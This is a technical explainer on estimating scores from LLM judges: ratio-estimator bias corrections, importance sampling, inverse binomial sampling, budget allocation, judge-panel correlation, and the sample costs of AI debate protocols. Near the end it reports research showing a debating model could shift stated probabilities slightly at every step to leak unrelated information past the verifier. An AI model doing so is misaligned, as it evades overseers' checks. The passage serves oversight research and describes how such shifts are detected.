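Counting is noisier than pooling token probabilities. For the earlier judge, whose traces are half clear (a = 0.90, b = 0.10) and half muddled (a = 0.04, b = 0.16), θ is 0.783, and counting needs about eleven calls to be as accurate as pooling four traces. Pooling helps less when each trace determines the verdict.

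### Correcting the ratio afterwards

The jackknife estimates the bias by leaving out one trace at a time. Suppose the expected estimate from K traces is θ + c/K, for some unknown c. From K − 1 traces it is then θ + c/(K − 1). Multiplying the first by K and the second by K − 1 and subtracting leaves

Kθ + c − (K − 1)θ − c = θ.

The jackknife estimate is K times the pooled ratio, minus (K − 1) times the average of the K ratios obtained by leaving out one trace at a time. It needs no extra judge calls.

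With two traces, omitting one leaves a ratio equal to the other's normalized score. If both traces are clear, the jackknife gives 2 × 0.90 − 0.90 = 0.90, and if both are muddled it gives 0.20. With one of each, it gives 2 × 0.783 − 0.55 = 1.017. The average is (0.90 + 0.20)/4 + 1.017/2 = 0.783, which equals θ. But half the time the estimate is 1.017, which is not a valid probability and would rank the response above one that the judge always accepts. Replacing 1.017 with 1 lowers the average to 0.775. Even without that replacement, the jackknife has a higher root-mean-square error than the plain ratio, 0.340 compared with 0.297.

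Survey statisticians derived other corrections from the first-order formula for the bias. Let V be the sample variance of the valid mass m divided by K m̄², and let C be the sample covariance of a and m divided by K ā m̄. The plain ratio R̂ is too high by a proportion of about V − C. Tin's estimator (1965) is R̂(1 + C − V), and Beale's (1962) is R̂(1 + C)/(1 + V). The survey versions also adjust for population size, but that adjustment drops out here because a judge can write practically unlimited traces.

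Hartley and Ross found an unbiased estimator. It starts from the identity θ = E[s] + Cov(s, m)/v, where s = a/m is a trace's normalized score and v is the valid-verdict rate, and replaces the mean and the covariance with unbiased sample estimates. But v has to be known. A survey agency may know the corresponding figure from a census, but a developer would need many traces to learn v separately for each response. Estimating v from the same few traces would reintroduce the bias that comes from dividing by an estimate.

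### Choosing the first trace differently

In 1952, Midzuno and Sen independently proposed changing the sample instead of the formula. They pick the first unit with probability proportional to its size and the rest at random, and then compute the plain ratio. This multiplies the probability of each possible sample by m̄/v, so the expected estimate is

E[(ā/m̄) × (m̄/v)] = E[ā]/v = θ.

The method suits judges well. To get the first trace, the software generates a trace, draws its verdict token, and keeps the trace if the token is valid, which happens with probability m. Otherwise, it discards the trace and starts again. This takes 1/v traces on average. The software then adds K − 1 ordinary traces and pools all K. The discarded traces must stay out of the pool.

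The table compares these methods on the judge with clear and muddled traces.

| Method | Average calls | Expected estimate (θ = 0.783) | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | 4 | 0.736 | 0.170 |
| Jackknife | 4 | 0.803 | 0.159 |
| Beale | 4 | 0.775 | 0.159 |
| Tin | 4 | 0.783 | 0.158 |
| Hartley–Ross, with v known | 4 | 0.783 | 0.199 |
| Count of valid verdicts | 4 | 0.783 | 0.287 |
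| Midzuno–Sen | 4.67 | 0.783 | 0.118 |

Tin's near-perfect average is partly luck, since its bias is −0.052 with two traces. Midzuno–Sen has the lowest error, and the extra calls don't explain this, because the plain ratio still has an error of 0.138 with five traces. Most of the error in the first four rows comes from the one in sixteen samples where every trace is muddled. All four formulas return 0.20 for these samples because they contain no evidence of clear traces. Midzuno–Sen makes such samples a third as common.

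It is also the only correction for pooled probabilities that works with a single trace. The others estimate the bias from the spread between traces, so they need more than one. The developer calls the judge until a trace passes the check, then reports that trace's normalized score. In the example, the accepted trace is clear five times in six, so the score averages (5 × 0.90 + 0.20)/6 = 0.783.

### Bias-reduced importance sampling

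When the traces come from a different judge, the importance weight takes the place of the valid mass. Midzuno–Sen sampling would then require a first trace drawn in proportion to its weight, which means a trace from the target judge itself. BR-SNIS, the method of Cardoso and colleagues, gets closer to such a trace by repeated resampling:

1. Take any trace as the current one.
2. Put it in a pool with N − 1 fresh traces from the proposal, the judge that is available.
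3. Compute the self-normalized estimate from the pool.
4. Choose the next current trace from the pool, with probability proportional to weight, and return to step 2.

As the rounds go on, the current trace behaves more and more like a draw from the target, and the estimate from each pool approaches the right average. The final estimate averages the pools after discarding some early ones. If the largest weight is ω times the mean weight, the bound on the bias of one pool's estimate shrinks in each round by the factor

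κ = (2ω − 1)/(2ω + N − 2).

In the earlier example of careful and quick traces, θ is 0.60 and the largest weight is 4, so κ is 0.5 for pools of eight. The actual bias falls faster. If the first current trace comes from the proposal, the bias is 0.094 in the first pool, 0.029 in the second, 0.009 in the third and 0.003 in the fourth, by which point the method has used 29 traces. Plain self-normalization over 32 traces has a bias of 0.025, but it is less noisy than the fourth pool alone, which contains only eight traces. To recover some precision, Cardoso and colleagues shuffle the traces, run the procedure again and average the results, which takes computing time but no new samples.

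The experiments did not involve language models. On an artificial problem in seven dimensions with 16,384 samples, the method cut the bias by a factor of almost ten and raised the mean squared error by about 20 percent. Discarding fewer early pools cut the bias by a factor of about three and raised the error by 10 percent. In a statistical model of forest cover, the method cut the error of the predicted probabilities from 0.0028 to 0.0014 with 32 samples. It also improved the training of a model of handwritten digits.

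The theory requires the weights to have an upper limit, but long reasoning traces can have extreme weights. If the largest weight is 10,000 times the mean, a pool of 129 traces gives a κ of 0.994, and halving the bound takes about 109 rounds, or 14,000 traces. Calling the target judge is a better option for developers who have access to it.

### Sampling until the first acceptance

No fixed number of verdicts gives an unbiased estimate of log p, where p is the probability that a valid verdict is a yes. Letting the number vary does. In inverse binomial sampling, the software calls the judge until the first yes, at call N, and returns

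−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N − 1)),

or zero if the first verdict is a yes. If the first yes comes at the fourth call, the estimate is −1.83.

To see that this is unbiased, consider the term 1/k. It enters the sum only if the first k verdicts are all no, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The expected estimate is therefore

−(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …,

which is the series for log p. The variance is the sum of (1 − p)ᵏ/k² and never exceeds π²/6, or 1.64.

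| p | log p | Average calls (1/p) | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.69 | 2 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | 10 | 1.14 |
| 0.01 | −4.61 | 100 | 1.26 |

A single estimate is noisy, but averaging R repeats divides the variance by R. Van Opheusden and colleagues show that the method's variance is within about 30 percent of the theoretical minimum. When they fitted three models of human behaviour, the method generally recovered the parameters more accurately than a fixed number of simulations that used the same computation on average. They argue that bias does more harm than noise here because a fit adds up many logarithms, so the noise partly cancels but the bias does not.

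The main drawback for a judge is that the running time depends on the response. If seven responses in a group have p = 0.5 and the eighth has p = 0.01, the group needs 114 calls on average, 100 of them for the eighth. If the judge never accepts a response, the procedure never ends. A developer will therefore cap the number of calls, which cuts the series off. With a cap of 100, a response with p = 0.01 gets an estimate that is too high by 0.22 on average.

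Counting calls without a valid verdict as rejections makes the estimate approach log(θv) instead of log θ. The share of yeses among the same verdicts is a biased estimate of p. In a run that stops at the first yes, after N verdicts, that share is 1/N, which averages 0.69 when p is 0.5.

### More verdicts or more responses?

For an average over a benchmark, the answer depends on what a response costs. With M responses and n independent verdicts on each, the variance of the average share of yeses is

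(Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/n)/M.

If judge calls were the only cost, one verdict per response would be best, because another response reduces both terms. If writing a response costs c times as much as judging it once, the best number of verdicts is

n = √(c × E[p(1 − p)]/Var(p)).

Suppose p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so E[p(1 − p)] is twice Var(p), and a response costs as much as eight verdicts. Then the best number of verdicts per response, n, is 4. A budget equal to the cost of 1,800 verdicts covers 150 responses with four verdicts each, for a standard error of 0.029. Spending the same budget on 200 responses with one verdict each, or 75 with sixteen each, gives a standard error of 0.035.

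This calculation assumes an unbiased score, but nearly all of the error is bias in the earlier example, which pooled four traces for each of 400 responses with clear and muddled traces. Using the same number of calls to sample sixteen traces for each of 100 responses cuts the root-mean-square error from 0.048 to about 0.01.

Picking the best response requires a different balance between the number of candidates and the number of verdicts on each. The next table shows the results of dividing 64 verdicts among candidates with evenly spread p, keeping the one with the most yeses and breaking ties at random.

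| Candidates | Verdicts on each | Winner's average p |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.78 |

When each candidate gets only one verdict, about half of them tie for first place, and the choice among them is random. The judge ranks candidates well when there are only four, but those four may not include a very good one.

### Spending more on uncertain responses

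*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) points out that uniform allocation wastes calls on responses to which the judge gives the same verdict every time. A developer can minimize the largest error by allocating calls in proportion to the variance of each response's verdicts. For example, suppose there are 100 calls for two responses, with p = 0.50 and p = 0.95. Fifty calls each give standard errors of 0.071 and 0.031, while 84 and 16 calls give 0.055 for both.

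*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several judges with different prices. It proves that the best plan for each response is to spend its whole budget on the judge with the lowest product of cost per call and variance. Suppose one judge costs 1 per call and has a variance of 0.24, and another costs 10 and has a variance of 0.05. With a budget of 100, averaging 100 calls to the first judge gives a variance of 0.0024, while averaging 10 calls to the second gives 0.005, so the cheaper judge is better.

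Because the variances are unknown, the algorithm starts by sampling every judge on every response. It then adds a margin to each estimated variance before allocating the rest of the budget, so that a judge isn't treated as noise-free after a few identical scores. For large budgets, the main term of its error bound matches that of an allocation made with known variances. In tests on stored scores from three judges, it was more accurate than uniform allocation.

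The algorithm uses the trial scores only for planning and leaves them out of the final average, which prevents a new bias. Suppose a developer takes two verdicts, stops if they agree, and otherwise takes two more and reports the share of yeses among all four. For a response with p = 0.70, the reported score averages 0.742, because the extra verdicts move the score toward 0.70 on average when the first two disagree, but a unanimous pair is never corrected.

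The theory also assumes that all judges have the same expected score for a response, but AI judges often differ. This may be why the errors in the tests levelled off above zero. The assumption is risky with yes-or-no verdicts, because their variance depends on θ. If one judge accepts a bad response with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.40, their variances are 0.01 and 0.24. If both judges cost the same, the algorithm would spend the whole budget on the first, even though it is nearly always wrong.

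### Diminishing returns from more judges

Repeated calls to one judge share all of its systematic error, so many developers use a panel. If the errors of n judges have the same variance and an average correlation ρ, the average of their scores is as accurate as that of

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, however large the panel.

| Source | Judges | Average correlation | Effective number | Limit (1/ρ) |
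|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthAVE | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes | 9 | about 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| RoPoLL, two HelpSteer datasets | 13 | 0.49 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| RoPoLL, UltraFeedback | 13 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check labels for online shopping, judges from the same model family had a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. Adding a new model family therefore helps more than adding a new prompt for a family already in use. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the first five judges provided 90 percent of the independence that all nine did. *RoPoLL* (2026) suggests that correlations were highest on UltraFeedback because GPT-4 wrote the dataset's reference labels. Judges' scores also correlate because some responses really are better, so limits computed from raw scores may be too low.

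The evidence on whether panels help is mixed. The *SynthAVE* panel beat each of its members. The nine-judge panel, which decided how pairs of sentences relate, beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on the other two.

Once sampling noise is small, it may be better to use the budget for a different test than for more verdicts. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B grade solutions to research-level mathematics problems 64 times each. The AUC, the chance that a correct solution outscores a wrong one, was 71.4 percent. They also tried giving the model a candidate solution as an example and measuring how often it then solved related problems with known answers. This raised the AUC to 79.6 percent with about the same amount of computation. The gain was only two points with a larger Qwen3 model,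 and the method needs experts to write the related problems.

### What a worst-case guarantee costs

Some debate protocols take enough samples to ensure that estimation error rarely decides the outcome. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) considers a model that works through a long task, such as a review of medical studies, in which some steps require judgement. At each of these steps, the model states the probability that a judge would answer yes to a question, such as whether a study has a clear flaw. An opposing model can stop the process and dispute one of these probabilities. The verifier then asks the judge that question many times and compares the share of yes answers with the stated probability.

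The number of samples depends on K, which here measures how sensitive the final answer is to the individual steps. If no step's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up, and the verifier draws

r = 192 d² ln 100

samples. It rules against the first model if the sampled share is off by 1/(4d) or more.

| K | Allowed difference | Verifier samples |
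|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0017 | 19.9 million |
| 2 | 0.0008 | 79.6 million |
| 10 | 0.00017 | 1.99 billion |

With this many samples, the correct side wins with probability at least 0.6. For a fixed K, the number of samples does not grow with the length of the task, and the verifier draws them only if there is a dispute. But the original proposal has human raters answer the question, and even an AI judge at a tenth of a cent per call would cost about $20,000 for one dispute at K = 1.

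A tighter inequality would reduce the number of samples only somewhat. The proof requires the verifier's estimate to be within 1/(8d) of the truth with 98 percent probability. By Hoeffding's inequality, 3.3 million samples are enough for this at K = 1, a sixth of the number in the protocol. The number is still large because the estimate must be accurate to 0.0008, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the error. If the verifier could allow a difference of 0.05, about 3,700 samples would be enough.

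The check guards against sampling error in a disputed step, but not against a small error repeated at every step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a model can shift every stated probability by up to 1/(16d), or 0.0004 at K = 1, with almost no effect on its chance of winning. Over many steps, these shifts can reveal information unrelated to the question under debate. To catch them, the opponent may also challenge the average deviation over the last W steps, which detects shifts as small as 1/(d√W). Detecting a shift of 1/(16d) takes a window of 256 steps, which requires 5.1 billion samples at K = 1 if the verifier draws the full sample for each step.

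A newer protocol needs far fewer verdicts. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), one model divides a claim into smaller claims and a second model assigns each a probability. The first model then picks a smaller claim and marks its probability as too high or too low, and the process repeats until a claim is simple enough to judge directly. The final reward is the verdict minus the assigned probability, with the sign reversed if the first model marked the probability as too high. This reward is linear in the verdict, so a single random verdict would give the right reward on average.

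The protocol instead requires more computation from the debaters and can weaken the training signal. The second model's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each level, so the protocol suits only small q. The first model is sure to win with a correct argument only if small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims cannot change the conclusion much. If a change of ε can alter the conclusion with probability at most 4ε, and the debate has three levels, the guaranteed average payoff for a correct argument is only 1/256.
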